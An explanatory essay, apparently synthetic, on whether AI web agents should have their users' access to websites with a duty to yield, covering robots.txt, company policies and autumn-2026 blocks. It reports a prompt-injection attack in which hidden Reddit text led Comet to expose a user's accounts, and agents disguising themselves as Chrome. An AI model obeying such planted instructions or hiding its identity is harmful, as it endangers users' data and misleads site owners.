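# Should AI agents get the same web access as people, with a duty to yield?

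## What web agents do and what stands in their way

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks with some independence. Since 2025 OpenAI, Google, Perplexity, Meta and others have released agents that use websites on people's behalf to look things up, fill in forms, buy shoes and book flights. Many websites refuse to serve these agents, even when the user is a customer with an account. Some people think an agent should be allowed wherever its user is, while others would let each site decide. A middle position would let agents in on the same terms as their users, provided they give way to people when a site cannot serve everyone at once.

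Suppose someone asks a web agent to book a table for four at a quiet restaurant near the station on Friday at eight. The agent's language model breaks the task into steps (find restaurants, open a booking page, check whether eight o'clock is free, fill in the form) and controls a web browser to carry them out. Each time the browser opens a page, it sends a request to the site's server. The request carries the network address it came from and a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the visiting software. The server returns a three-digit status code and, if the request succeeds, the page.

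The agent then has to work out what is on the page. Many agents do this partly from a screenshot. web.dev's guide *Build agent-friendly websites* advises site builders to make every necessary button larger than 8 square pixels, since the model's visual analysis may filter out anything smaller, and to keep the "Add to cart" button in the same place on every product page. Once the agent has found the right boxes, it enters Friday, eight o'clock and four people, types the user's name and phone number and, if its makers were careful, asks the user before the final click. The restaurant's booking system looks for a free table and sends back a confirmation or a notice that nothing is left.

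Many things can stop the errand before that reply arrives. The site may have a *rate limit*, a cap on how many requests one visitor may make in a given time, and answer any excess requests with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests". It may use a CAPTCHA, a test such as picking out the photographs with traffic lights in them, to tell people from programs. It may require a login, or have terms of use that forbid automated visitors. The site owner may not have had agents in mind. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes blocks for security, blocks that a company sets by hand, and mistakes in which a filter takes an agent for a scraper, a program that copies a site's content.

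### Crawlers, fetches and agents

Site owners have dealt with automated visitors for thirty years, most of them crawlers. A crawler collects pages in bulk for its operator, to build a search index or, more recently, to train a language model, and no particular person is waiting for each page. OpenAI runs GPTBot to gather training data and OAI-SearchBot to supply ChatGPT's search results.

A fetch is narrower. When someone asks ChatGPT a question whose answer depends on a web page, a program named ChatGPT-User fetches that page. It serves one person's question and usually needs a handful of pages at most. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) still classed this as crawling, along with collecting training data and indexing pages for AI search. That classification made sense when fetching pages was most of what an assistant did on the web.

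Unlike either of these, an agent that clicks and buys changes things on the other side, such as how many tables a restaurant has free or how much money is in a bank account. A mistaken fetch uses a little of the site's bandwidth, but somebody has to undo a mistaken purchase. When such an agent acts on a website at the request of a particular person, it is a *user-directed agent*, and the dispute is mostly about these agents.

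Where an agent runs also affects how easily a site can identify it. Some agents work inside the user's own browser, either as an extension or, like Perplexity's Comet, as a browser with the agent built in. Their requests come from the user's network address, with the user's saved logins and often the same user-agent string as an ordinary browser, so the server has little information to distinguish the agent from the user. Other agents run on their provider's machines. Google says agents on its infrastructure use Google-Agent to navigate the web and act at a user's request, and it publishes both the user-agent string and the network addresses. Google's *Changelog* for its crawling documentation dates the new name to 20 March 2026. A site owner can recognise Google-Agent in the server logs and block it with a line or two of configuration. An agent with a published name is therefore easier to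 block than one that looks like Chrome, which gives agent makers an incentive not to identify their agents.

### robots.txt and what it leaves out

The oldest way for a site owner to give instructions to automated visitors is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a site. Martijn Koster, a software engineer who ran one of the first web indexes, proposed it in 1994 after crawlers had overloaded some servers with rapid requests. Longreads' *The text file that runs the internet* (2024), which introduces an article by David Pierce in The Verge, describes it as a "gentleperson's agreement" that crawlers had honoured for 30 years. It became a formal internet standard, RFC 9309, only in 2022, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do*.

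A restaurant's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Claude-User
Disallow: /account/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Disallow: /book/
```

Under RFC 9309, a crawler follows only the group of lines that carries its own name, or the group with the asterisk if no group names it. Where two rules cover the same page, the longer, more specific one applies. The restaurant is asking GPTBot to stay away entirely. Claude-User, the program that fetches pages for users of Anthropic's Claude, may read everything except the account pages. It may read the booking pages because the asterisk group does not apply to a program with its own group, which is easy to overlook when writing one of these files. The restaurant is asking all other programs to keep out of both the account pages and the booking pages.

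A site's robots.txt file lists the pages that automated programs should not request, but it does not block them. RFC 9309, which defines the file's rules, states that they are not a form of access authorization, so a server that publishes the file will still send a disallowed booking page to any program that requests it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission* gives the usual view that ignoring the file is bad manners but not illegal.

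Robots.txt also lets a site owner say little more than which programs may open which pages. The restaurant can keep obedient programs off its booking pages, but it can't specify that a program may book one table per customer, may book only after its user has confirmed, or should come back later when the server is busy. Some operators honour Crawl-delay, an unofficial line that sets a pause between requests. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a second file, agent-permissions.json, in which a site would list the interactions it permits. Compliance would still be voluntary, but the proposal assumes that many agents would comply if sites gave them rules to follow.

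Robots.txt also works only on visitors it can name. According to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026), Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use when it moved against Meta's shopping agent in September 2026 because there was no user agent for robots.txt to name.

Suppose the program does have a name. Do operators apply robots.txt to the pages their users ask for? They have published different answers.

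- OpenAI tells site owners that GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot can be managed through the file. For ChatGPT-User it gives a warning: because a user initiates these visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply".
- Google goes further. Its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules", on the same reasoning, and Google-Agent is on that list. PPC Land's *Google agent joins the crawler list* sets out the whole scheme: Google's common crawlers always respect the file when they crawl automatically, its special-case crawlers may or may not depending on agreements about the product, and its user-triggered fetchers do not.
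- Anthropic takes the opposite line and honours the file for all three of its named bots, Claude-User included. It adds that they will not try to get past CAPTCHAs on the sites they crawl.
- Perplexity's position is close to Google's. Its Perplexity-User generally ignores the file, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports in a comparison of the companies' policies.

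OpenAI, Google and Perplexity argue that robots.txt was meant for programs that roam the web unprompted, not for programs that fetch a page a person asked for. That seems fair for a single fetch. A browser does not check robots.txt before it shows its user a page, and it is hard to see why a program that fetches the same page for the same person should. But the argument is a considerable stretch when one question can send a program to dozens of pages, and Anthropic's policy shows that a company can run a popular assistant without relying on it.

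None of this fully settles the restaurant errand. Google's policy clearly covers it, since Google-Agent exists to perform actions. Anthropic's promise covers fetches, but the company gives the hosted browsers that complete tasks for users a separate name, Claude-Agent, and separate documentation. A site owner who wants to state a preference about each kind of visit has to learn a list of names and keep it current. Search Engine Journal notes that blocking Anthropic's or OpenAI's training crawler does not block that company's search crawler or user-requested fetcher.

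### The blocks and openings of autumn 2026

Many site owners now block bots instead of asking them to stay away. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, changed its default settings for domains that join on or after 15 September 2026. On pages with advertisements, it now blocks training crawlers and agents by default but lets search crawlers through. Cloudflare blocks the bots it recognises at its own network, whether or not their operators follow robots.txt.

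Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that sends emails, books travel and shops, and Amazon promptly blocked it. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself as an AI while browsing and had no authorization to enter customers' accounts, according to *亞馬遜、Yelp聯手金融航空業 築牆封殺AI購物助手* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language survey of the blocks. Within two months Amazon had also blocked the shopping bot of Elon Musk's xAI. Users have posted about the same trouble with OpenAI's Dots and an agent from a company named Instinct, but no one has confirmed the cause. Amazon had already sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, which it accuses of passing for Chrome. Amazon also has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys other brands' goods on those brands' sites.

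The Verge's October article has the fullest list of the refusals, and Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes it at length. The cases differ from one another more than the headline suggests.

The review site Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only AI agents that pay for its data licensing program. Its deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and others are expected to bring in tens of millions of dollars a year.

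The Verge reports that Delta Air Lines prevents agents from booking tickets for users. According to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Engadget's reporting, Delta told TechCrunch that it has no integration for booking through outside agents, but did not confirm that it deliberately blocks any particular tool. 何 reports that Delta is evaluating the technology. An agent that tries to book a Delta flight will probably fail, but a deliberate ban looks unproven.

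The banks have been much blunter. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let in every outside agent. "You don't want rogue agents," he said, as Hong (2026) reports in *'You don't want rogue agents'*. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, objected in particular to agents that log in with a customer's shared password and read the screen to move money, and warned that customers who hand over their credentials may be liable for any resulting losses. Charles Schwab, the brokerage, says it counts dozens of attempts a week by agents to transfer clients' funds and stops them all. That is a small number for a firm with tens of millions of accounts, but it includes only the attempts Schwab noticed. By late October the restrictions had spread through the industry, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over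 Account Access Concerns*. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) adds Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi to the banks restricting agents.

Even so, banks still allow agents some access. JPMorgan supports what it calls customer-authorized data sharing, in which a customer permits an intermediary to pass account information to another company. Muse can see its users' balances and transactions through one such intermediary, Plaid, but cannot act on the accounts. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital went further by letting ChatGPT, Claude and Grok place trades if the user approves each one, though they cannot make payments or withdraw money.

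Sites can also block agents unintentionally. Muse ran into verification checks on Walmart's site, even though Walmart is one of Meta's partners. Walmart said it had not built those checks to stop Muse. Users have also found that their agents no longer work on Cars.com and Amtrak, and it isn't clear whether either company chose to block them.

Walmart has still opened its site to at least one agent. Meta has signed up Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and other retailers to let Muse shop on their sites. These deals admit one company's agent to a list of shops, and they don't appear to help people who use a different agent or shop somewhere smaller.

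Shopify, whose software runs online stores for other businesses, opened up in a very different way. On 28 September it extended its support for WebMCP, which lets a web page offer an agent in the visitor's browser a set of ready-made actions, so the agent doesn't have to find the right buttons. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) explains that agents could already search a Shopify store and fill a cart, and can now also read the checkout, change the address or shipping option, apply a discount code and place the order once the buyer confirms it. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) also reports that the buyer must confirm. Shopify said the tools "don't expose a new API or require merchant configuration". McSaveney, who writes for store owners in New Zealand, points out that merchants did not switch the feature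 on themselves and that the documentation describes no way to switch it off.

In October Shopify added a way for agents to shop without a browser. Its Shop MCP service lets an agent search a catalogue of more than a billion products and prepare a purchase for the buyer to approve (EconoTimes, *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*, 2026).

The most recent efforts aim to make agents recognisable, but they don't require any site to admit agents. On 17 November, Google published a guide for site owners who want to make sure Google-Agent can access their sites. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a protocol called Poppy, which covers how a personal agent identifies itself, obtains its customer's permission and deals with a business.

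### The proposal

Whether an agent can use a website currently depends on the site, the company that made the agent and sometimes whether a filter misfires. The person who sent it may have every right to book a table, but that counts for very little. The proposal would replace this with a general rule that gives agents the same web access as people and a duty to yield.

*Equal access* is the rule that a user-directed agent may do on a site whatever its user may do there. The user's limits also apply to the agent. If a box office sells two tickets to each customer, the agent may buy two, and an agent whose user has no account cannot see pages that require a login. The rule would end bans that apply only because the visitor is a program. Amazon's block on Muse would be hard to justify under this rule. So would JPMorgan's, since customers may move their own money, though that result is less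 comfortable. Equal access does not help crawlers, because a crawler has no particular user whose permissions it could use.

The *duty to yield* is the rule that an agent gives way to people when there is contention, meaning that not everyone can be served at once. If an agent and a person are both trying to book a restaurant's last table, the agent must let the person have it. When there are enough tables for everyone, the rule has no effect, and the agent books one as its user would have.

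When an agent yields, how much its user loses depends on what is in short supply. Sometimes it is server capacity, and pages slow down or fail because too many requests arrive together. The agent can wait a few seconds or minutes and try again, and its user may never notice. But with the last table at a restaurant, or a ticket to a concert that sells out in minutes, waiting usually means the user goes without. The same is true of places in public services, such as driving tests, visa interviews and clinic appointments, except that there is no second provider to try, and the people competing for a place may need it badly, whether or not they have an agent.

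## The case for letting an agent in wherever its user may go

Most defenders of equal access don't ask for a duty to yield. They argue that if a person may open a page, compare prices or cancel a subscription, that person may have software do it, and a website needs a good reason to refuse.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) make the most careful version of this case in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. Most of them are academics in philosophy, law and computer science, and Boulos works at the AI company Imbue. They think agents can now handle many online errands and are limited mostly by whether websites let them in. Websites decide this using rules developed for crawlers and scrapers, which did things no person could do by hand, usually for the benefit of whoever ran them. By contrast, a developer can restrict an agent to tasks its user is able and entitled to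 perform.

### From the user's entitlement to the agent's

With the restaurant booking as the example, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The user is entitled to use the site. She can open the booking page and reserve a table.
2. A person can exercise an entitlement through a delegate, and the delegate needs no entitlement of its own.
3. An agent is such a delegate if the user has authorised it, it keeps to her purposes, and it faces the same limits she does.
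4. So a site that blocks the agent blocks the user from exercising her own entitlement, and there should be a strong presumption against doing that.

The second step has a long history in law and ethics. Pattison and colleagues point to surrogates in medicine, who decide for patients who can't decide for themselves. On this view, a hospital that shuts out the surrogate also shuts out the patient. They also draw on agency law, the rules about people who act for others. A human agent owes the principal (the person they act for) loyalty, care and obedience, and has no authority beyond what the principal gave. Likewise, if a user asks an AI agent to book a table and it also copies the restaurant's pages to train its maker's next model, the user's delegation doesn't cover the copying.

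The move to step 4 is shakier. An unconscious patient has no way to decide except through the surrogate, whereas most people whose agent fails to book a table can open the page and do it themselves. The block costs them some time and removes one way of using an entitlement they still have. (The medical comparison fits better for people who can't easily use the page at all.)

The News/Media Alliance, which supports Amazon in its lawsuit against Perplexity, objects that users cannot "pass along" their access to password-protected areas when the site owner has told the third party to stay out. Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, argues that delegation should govern on whose behalf an agent acts, while platform permission should govern where it may act. Under that view, a site could refuse an agent even if its user had authorized it.

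So Pattison and colleagues need a reason why a site that admits a person shouldn't also choose how that person visits. Their reason is that a site shouldn't make access depend on which browser a visitor uses, and an agent, they say, is in effect the browser the user has picked.

### What a site could still refuse

Pattison and colleagues add two principles to delegation: transparency and proportional restriction. They don't think an agent may do whatever it likes once it has access to a site.

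Sites would have to disclose which agents they admit, what they block and why. At present, a customer whose agent keeps failing often can't tell whether the site is blocking it or the agent can't do the task well, as users stuck on Cars.com and Amtrak have found. Agents, in turn, would have to identify themselves and the person they act for. If that person could have visited anonymously, the agent should be able to show that someone has authorised it without saying who.

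Under proportional restriction, a site may limit agents only in response to a concrete risk. The evidence can come from incidents, audits and observed misuse, or from safety tests that show a credible way for the harm to happen. Speculation about what might go wrong isn't enough. The limit must then pass a three-part test:

- It is rationally connected to its aim, meaning that it is well suited to achieving it.
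- It is necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
- Its costs do not outweigh its benefits.

They accept server load and infrastructure costs as grounds for limiting agents, along with fraud, safety (such as an agent buying controlled substances), the privacy of third parties, and conduct that would be illegal if the user did it herself, such as insider trading. They also allow that some places, such as online support groups, may keep agents out to stay human, but they treat this as an exception that needs its own justification. They reject limits that lock in customers' data, protect a site's competitive position or favour its own agent, even if the site describes them as security measures. They are more tentative about lost advertising revenue, saying only that it "may" turn out to be a bad reason.

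Necessity is probably the hardest part of the test for sites to pass. Pattison and colleagues accept fraud as a ground for restricting agents, and a bank that shuts out every agent surely reduces fraud. But Scalable Capital lets agents place trades if the user approves each one, so a broker that refused all trading by agents would have to explain why approval wouldn't be enough. Scalable also bars agents from making payments, which suggests that JPMorgan's refusal to let them move money might well pass.

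### Should an agent have to identify itself?

The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas reached a similar position in January 2026, in an essay on why AI agents can't book flights. Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, lists their conditions. Users would have a right to deploy an agent that

- runs in the user's browser, under the user's own logins,
- does nothing the user hasn't asked for,
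- declares itself to the site as an AI working for a particular user, and
- collects only the data it needs to complete the transaction.

People already hire personal shoppers and install browser extensions that apply coupons, and Fradkin and Imas see no reason to treat help from an AI differently. According to PPC Land, they worry that sites will block "bring-your-own" agents and leave customers with "bowling-shoe" agents, which the sites provide and control. Fradkin himself has worked for Amazon.

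Fradkin and Imas accept that agents create new dangers, such as prompt injection, in which text hidden on a page changes what the agent does. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes an attack on Comet that the browser company Brave demonstrated. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and hidden instructions there led it to expose the user's Perplexity account and Gmail messages. Fradkin and Imas would address this with security standards, and perhaps with sites certifying particular agents as safe, but they would not allow a general ban.

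Read strictly, their conditions exclude some well-known agents. Comet fails the third condition if Amazon is right that it disguises itself, and Google-Agent fails the first because it runs on Google's machines. Pattison and colleagues would admit an agent wherever it runs, provided the site can verify it.

Perplexity makes bolder claims. After Cloudflare accused it in August 2025 of getting around blocks, it replied that a program acting on a user's specific request should reach anything the user could, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Inside the looming AI-agents war*. On 31 October, Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity that it requires all AI agents to act transparently in its store. Perplexity replied publicly that a user's assistant has "exactly the same permissions you have" and accused Amazon of denying people the right to hire labour, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's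 *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site* reports. It also said that sites must not discriminate against users over their choice of AI, and that the assistant works for its user, "not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Constellation Research's *Perplexity, Amazon AI agent spat just the start* quotes another line from the same post, that the assistant "must be indistinguishable from you". This requirement contradicts both the transparency principle and the third condition of Fradkin and Imas. Amazon replied that apps which buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision whether to take part, as food-delivery apps do with restaurants. Pattison and colleagues would agree with Amazon about openness but reject the idea that the business can then refuse for any reason it likes.

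The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, has a more principled worry about identification than Perplexity's. It objects to parts of Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard by which automated visitors sign their requests so that sites can verify who operates them. EFF concedes that AI bots can strain websites and even take them offline, and it welcomes efforts to protect sites from overly aggressive ones. But it fears that a site able to recognise every bot could admit only a preapproved list and block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid. It also opposes a separate proposal that would let publishers use robots.txt to signal their preferences about AI uses. EFF wants the web's technical standards to stay neutral, and its position is broader than that of Pattison and colleagues because it defends crawlers and archivists as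 well as user-directed agents.

EFF's worry is a real problem for the scheme, which needs agents to identify themselves and sites to stop refusing agents without good reason. A technical standard can achieve the first on its own, but the second requires legislation or a regulator. Until one of those is in place, an agent that identifies itself mostly becomes easier to block.

### What users stand to gain

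The most obvious gain is time. In their chapter *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe it in terms of transaction costs, the costs of using a market, such as finding out prices, negotiating terms and checking that the other side keeps them. Agents could do much of this at very low cost. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to delegate work they now do themselves and to take on things they would never have bothered with. For example, an agent could diagnose a plumbing fault, find the parts, choose someone to do the repair and schedule the visit.

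Pattison and colleagues add that wealthy people already have lawyers, brokers and personal assistants to do this sort of work, and that agents could give everyone else similar help.

Agents could also make it easier to leave a shop or subscription. Customers stay partly because comparing the alternatives is tedious. An agent can read the pages shops already show to people, so the shops don't need to publish their data in a common format. It can skip the sponsored products and rank the rest by what its user cares about. Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, covers only goods sold on Amazon, as EFF's lawyers point out in McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection*.

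Finally, agents might give individuals some bargaining power against large platforms. Pattison and colleagues imagine agents challenging unfair charges, comparing standard terms that few people read, and finding other customers with the same grievance so that the customers can complain or leave together.

Little of this case rests on measurement yet. McSherry and colleagues cite an estimate for an older technology, which found that airlines could raise some prices by more than 20 percent by undermining fare-comparison services, costing consumers about $7.3 billion a year. The figure concerns comparison websites and comes from a brief written to win a case, but it suggests that blocking a comparison tool can cost consumers a lot of money. Shahidi and colleagues treat the overall effect of agents as an open empirical question. They warn that agents may cause congestion and lead sellers to obscure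 their prices, and that adopting an agent can make sense for each person while the combined result is worse than it could have been. Pattison and colleagues cite early evidence that weaker agents lose out when they negotiate with stronger ones, so the benefits may go disproportionately to people who can afford a better agent.

### Why an agent and not a friend?

Many services forbid customers to share an account. If a newspaper may stop a subscriber from lending her login to a friend, why can't it stop her from handing it to an agent?

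Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend may get something he would otherwise have had to pay for. The agent gets no private benefit from reading the article and was never going to subscribe, so the newspaper hasn't lost a customer.

That seems right about the software, but the company that runs it may well benefit. McSherry and colleagues, who are on Perplexity's side, explain that Comet keeps passwords on the user's device but may send Perplexity's servers the user's instructions, information about the current page and relevant browsing history. Perplexity needs some of this to work out the next click. Educated Guesswork points out that Perplexity could also train on pages it retrieves for users, and that the maker of an agentic browser could in principle use it to send requests no user had asked for. Educated Guesswork doesn't claim that Perplexity does either.

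*AI Agents are not ready* argues that the problem lies in the idea of delegation itself. When one person acts as another's agent, the law requires undivided loyalty to that principal. But trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does.

By Pattison and colleagues' own reasoning, the test is whether someone gets for free what they would otherwise have bought from the site. Profit alone doesn't meet that test, since a human travel agent takes a commission without the airline losing a ticket sale. But an agent's provider sometimes does meet it in Yelp's case. Yelp sells its data to AI companies, so when an agent reads Yelp's reviews for a user, the provider gets free use of something Yelp charges the provider's competitors for. The provider is then in the friend's position, and the "no benefit" answer fails.

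The view can be repaired, though the repair has drawbacks. Pattison and colleagues already say that an agent exceeds its authority if it gathers training data while doing the user's task. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* proposes a similar exception under US computer-access law. The provider would inherit the user's permission unless it used the session for its own ends, and the site would have to show that it did. In August 2026, an appeals court applying that law held that Comet's user, rather than Perplexity, was probably the one accessing Amazon.

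But the site sees only the requests. Wu replies that a site can examine those on its own servers and get the rest through the courts. A site's logs might show a request that served no user's task, but they would not show that the provider kept a copy of a page afterwards. This makes Fradkin and Imas's fourth condition, on data, more important than it looks. A provider that keeps nothing beyond what the task needs has a good answer to the newspaper. Without such a rule and a way to audit it, the newspaper has to rely on the provider's word.

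Yelp would still have a complaint, since it is selling exactly this kind of use.

### Is an agent just another browser?

Browser makers have long called a browser a "user agent", meaning fairly literally that it acts for the user. Educated Guesswork, whose author used to work at Mozilla, describes an old tension over who controls what appears on the screen. Site owners want the browser to show their pages as designed, adverts included. Users want to enlarge the text, translate the page or block the adverts, and the main standards bodies say that users' needs come first. On this view, a person who asks an agent to ignore sponsored listings is exercising the same kind of control.

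Comet's disguise also looks less unusual compared with other browsers. Vivaldi and Brave mostly send Chrome's user-agent string too, because sites often give worse service to browsers they don't recognise.

Defenders also ask where a site's control over its visitors' software would stop. If Amazon can dictate which software its customers use, another site could forbid ad blockers in its terms and sue Brave for including one. McSherry and colleagues note that in 2020 Facebook threatened the small company behind Friendly Social Browser under anti-hacking laws for offering a tool that changed how Facebook looked. The same reasoning would also apply to password managers and screen readers.

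This argument is strong on who chooses the software but much weaker on how much the software does. An ad blocker removes things from a page, which if anything reduces requests. An ordinary browser loads a page when its user clicks, but an agent does the clicking itself. Rinehart objects that a human shopper works at a human pace, while anyone can copy an agent and run the copies in parallel, which breaks the assumptions behind today's shopping sites. Pattison and colleagues report hearing from platforms that an agent answering a single query may generate 20 times the traffic of a person. That number is second-hand and comes from companies with an interest in it, but switching from Chrome to Firefox causes no comparable increase in traffic.

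The user's entitlement in step 1 didn't specify a rate limit, because people are too slow to need one. The restaurant didn't need to say how many times a minute a customer may check for a free table. Pattison and colleagues do require the agent to face the same limits as its user, and they describe agents that do only what the user is "able and entitled" to do. If "able" includes speed, delegation doesn't cover an agent that opens 400 pages in a minute, because its user couldn't do that.

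But some of the promised gains depend on that speed. Fradkin and Imas expect agents to weigh thousands of options across many sites, which no shopper could do in an evening. An agent working at its user's pace would still save her the evening, but it wouldn't search the whole market. An agent that does search the whole market is useful partly because it doesn't behave like a browser.

### How close this comes to a duty to yield

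Pattison and colleagues can give up part of the browser argument, because they already accept server load as a reason for limits. Suppose a restaurant's booking site slows badly at six on a Friday, with agents making up half the traffic. The restaurant could make agents wait until the rush is over. This passes all three parts of the test, because it helps, it is about the mildest measure that would, and the delay burdens the agents' users very little. Banning agents all year because of Friday evenings would fail the second part. In practice, the test leads to much the same result as a duty to yield.

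Pattison and colleagues extend the idea beyond servers to people's time. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing Wikipedia articles and writing new ones. Volunteers flagged it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles, since hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review changes.

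Their view still differs from a duty to yield in who has to act. Under proportional restriction, the site sets the limit and must be able to justify it. An agent that overloads a small site whose owner hasn't noticed, or doesn't know how to set a rate limit, breaks no principle until someone restricts it. A duty to yield would require the agent to slow down even then.

The two views also lead to different results when goods are scarce. If an agent books the last table on Friday a second before a person would have, the restaurant still fills its dining room and has no complaint. The booking didn't strain its web server, and nobody committed fraud or broke a law. A restaurant that wanted to keep the table for a person could invoke the exception for human spaces, but Pattison and colleagues wrote that exception with support groups in mind. None of their other grounds would let the restaurant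 turn the agent away.

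## The case for letting each site decide

A restaurant that wants a person to book its last table could turn agents away from its site. In the view of Amazon, Yelp and the big American banks, it wouldn't have to give a reason. Because the site belongs to the restaurant, it could admit one agent, refuse another and charge a third.

Companies that defend this freedom usually also cite stolen accounts, botched orders, lost advertising and communities that want to stay human, often all at once. Some of these reasons are much better than others.

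### Whose servers, and whose partners

In its lawsuit against Perplexity, Amazon asserts a right to "know and control who is accessing its private servers" (quoted in Educated Guesswork). Amazon has also said publicly that shopping apps should respect a business's choice about whether to take part, and it compared these apps to online travel agencies and food-delivery apps.

The comparison to a delivery app fits Perplexity's first attempt at shopping better than it fits Comet. Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that in November 2024 Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. A delivery app stands between the shop and the customer in roughly the same way. Comet instead signs in to the customer's own account and buys there.

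A better argument for leaving the choice to owners is that they want different things. In *Say it once*, a Cloudflare announcement from August 2026, Lee contrasts a furniture shop with a publisher. The shop may want AI companies to crawl everything, so that its sofa comes up when someone asks a chatbot for one that fits a small flat. The publisher, which depends on advertising, may want search engines to list its articles but no one to train AI on them. Owners do seem to choose selectively. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that about 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training and under 1% block search. Those figures cover only crawlers, so they don't directly show how owners would treat agents.

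The main objection is that some owners compete with the agents they refuse. Amazon, for example, has its own shopping tools, Rufus and Buy for Me. By the standard in Amazon's statement, any brand should be free to refuse Buy for Me on its site. Amazon also has a lot to lose if people start their shopping with a rival's agent. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that many shoppers now begin their product searches on Amazon, which gives it a strong grip on online spending.

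Pattison and colleagues concede that US antitrust law gives companies wide freedom here, since they have no general duty to help competitors. But they cite a case that went the other way, in which the medical supplier C.R. Bard redesigned its biopsy gun so that other makers' needles no longer fitted. A court held that this was anti-competitive because the redesign did nothing except shut rivals out. An agent block that does nothing for customers looks rather like Bard's redesign, though one that protects them from fraud is clearly different. So the charge of self-preference depends on how good Amazon's other reasons for blocking agents are, and not only on whether it has an agent of its own.

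### Accounts and money

The most specific objections in Kaba's letter to Perplexity concern security. Kaba wrote that Perplexity's terms give the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories, but disclaim responsibility for keeping them safe. Kaba also cited press reports of two weaknesses in Comet. One let an attacker hijack the assistant with a single click and use it to steal data. In the other, Comet would scan an obvious phishing email, visit the malicious site and prompt the user for bank login details. Both reports are from 2025, and Perplexity may have fixed those weaknesses since, but an agent that reads untrusted pages while signed in to someone's accounts remains an attractive target.

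This reason is stronger for banks, because money transferred to a thief is often gone for good, while a customer can send back the wrong shoes. When an agent signs in with the customer's password, the bank has little other evidence of who is signing in. It may not be able to tell the customer from her agent, or either of them from someone who has taken control of the agent. JPMorgan's finance chief raised a similar objection in October, and it applies even to an agent that behaves perfectly until somebody tricks it.

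Critics reply that security is an easy pretext, and Amazon's case gives them some support. EMARKETER reports that Amazon also changed its robots.txt file to keep out ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot. Neither program needs to sign in to a customer's account to work, so account security is a poor explanation for keeping them out.

Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop passing Comet off as Chrome, identify it openly, and "respect decisions Amazon makes" about agents in its store. The third demand would let Amazon refuse Comet even if it met the first two and passed a security audit.

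The security worry may still be valid, since a company can have both a good reason and a selfish one for the same block. One way to tell them apart would be to have the site publish a security standard and apply it to its own agent, then see whether it admits outside agents that pass. JPMorgan's customer-authorized data sharing already works a little like this.

### Who answers for a wrong order

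When an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer is likely to complain to the shop. Kaba argued that Comet may not pick the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way, so orders can arrive later and in more parcels. Customer Experience Dive quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying of outside agents in general that "the delivery estimates are frequently wrong, the prices are often wrong". He added that he expects Amazon to find ways to partner with such agents.

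People also order the wrong thing without an agent, and a customer who uses a careless agent has arguably accepted the risk. Blocking agents may even make some of the errors Jassy described worse, because an agent that can't open the live product page has to rely on an older copy or someone else's listing, and prices go out of date quickly.

Kaba's most convincing example is about returns. Customers who used Buy with Pro risked having trouble with returns because the order was in one of Perplexity's accounts. That problem mostly disappears when the agent uses the customer's own account and she confirms the purchase, as Shopify's checkout tools require. But an order can still go wrong solely because of the agent. A shop could reasonably ask the agent's maker to pay for that return, but only if it knows which orders came from agents. So the example supports Amazon's demand that agents identify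 themselves much better than it supports a ban.

### What a human visit earns

Kaba's letter never mentions advertising, but SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that the tens of billions of dollars Amazon could lose in advertising may be "at the heart of the matter". In its public reply, Perplexity similarly accused Amazon of caring more about sponsored results and "upsells and confusing offers" than about its customers, according to Digital Commerce 360.

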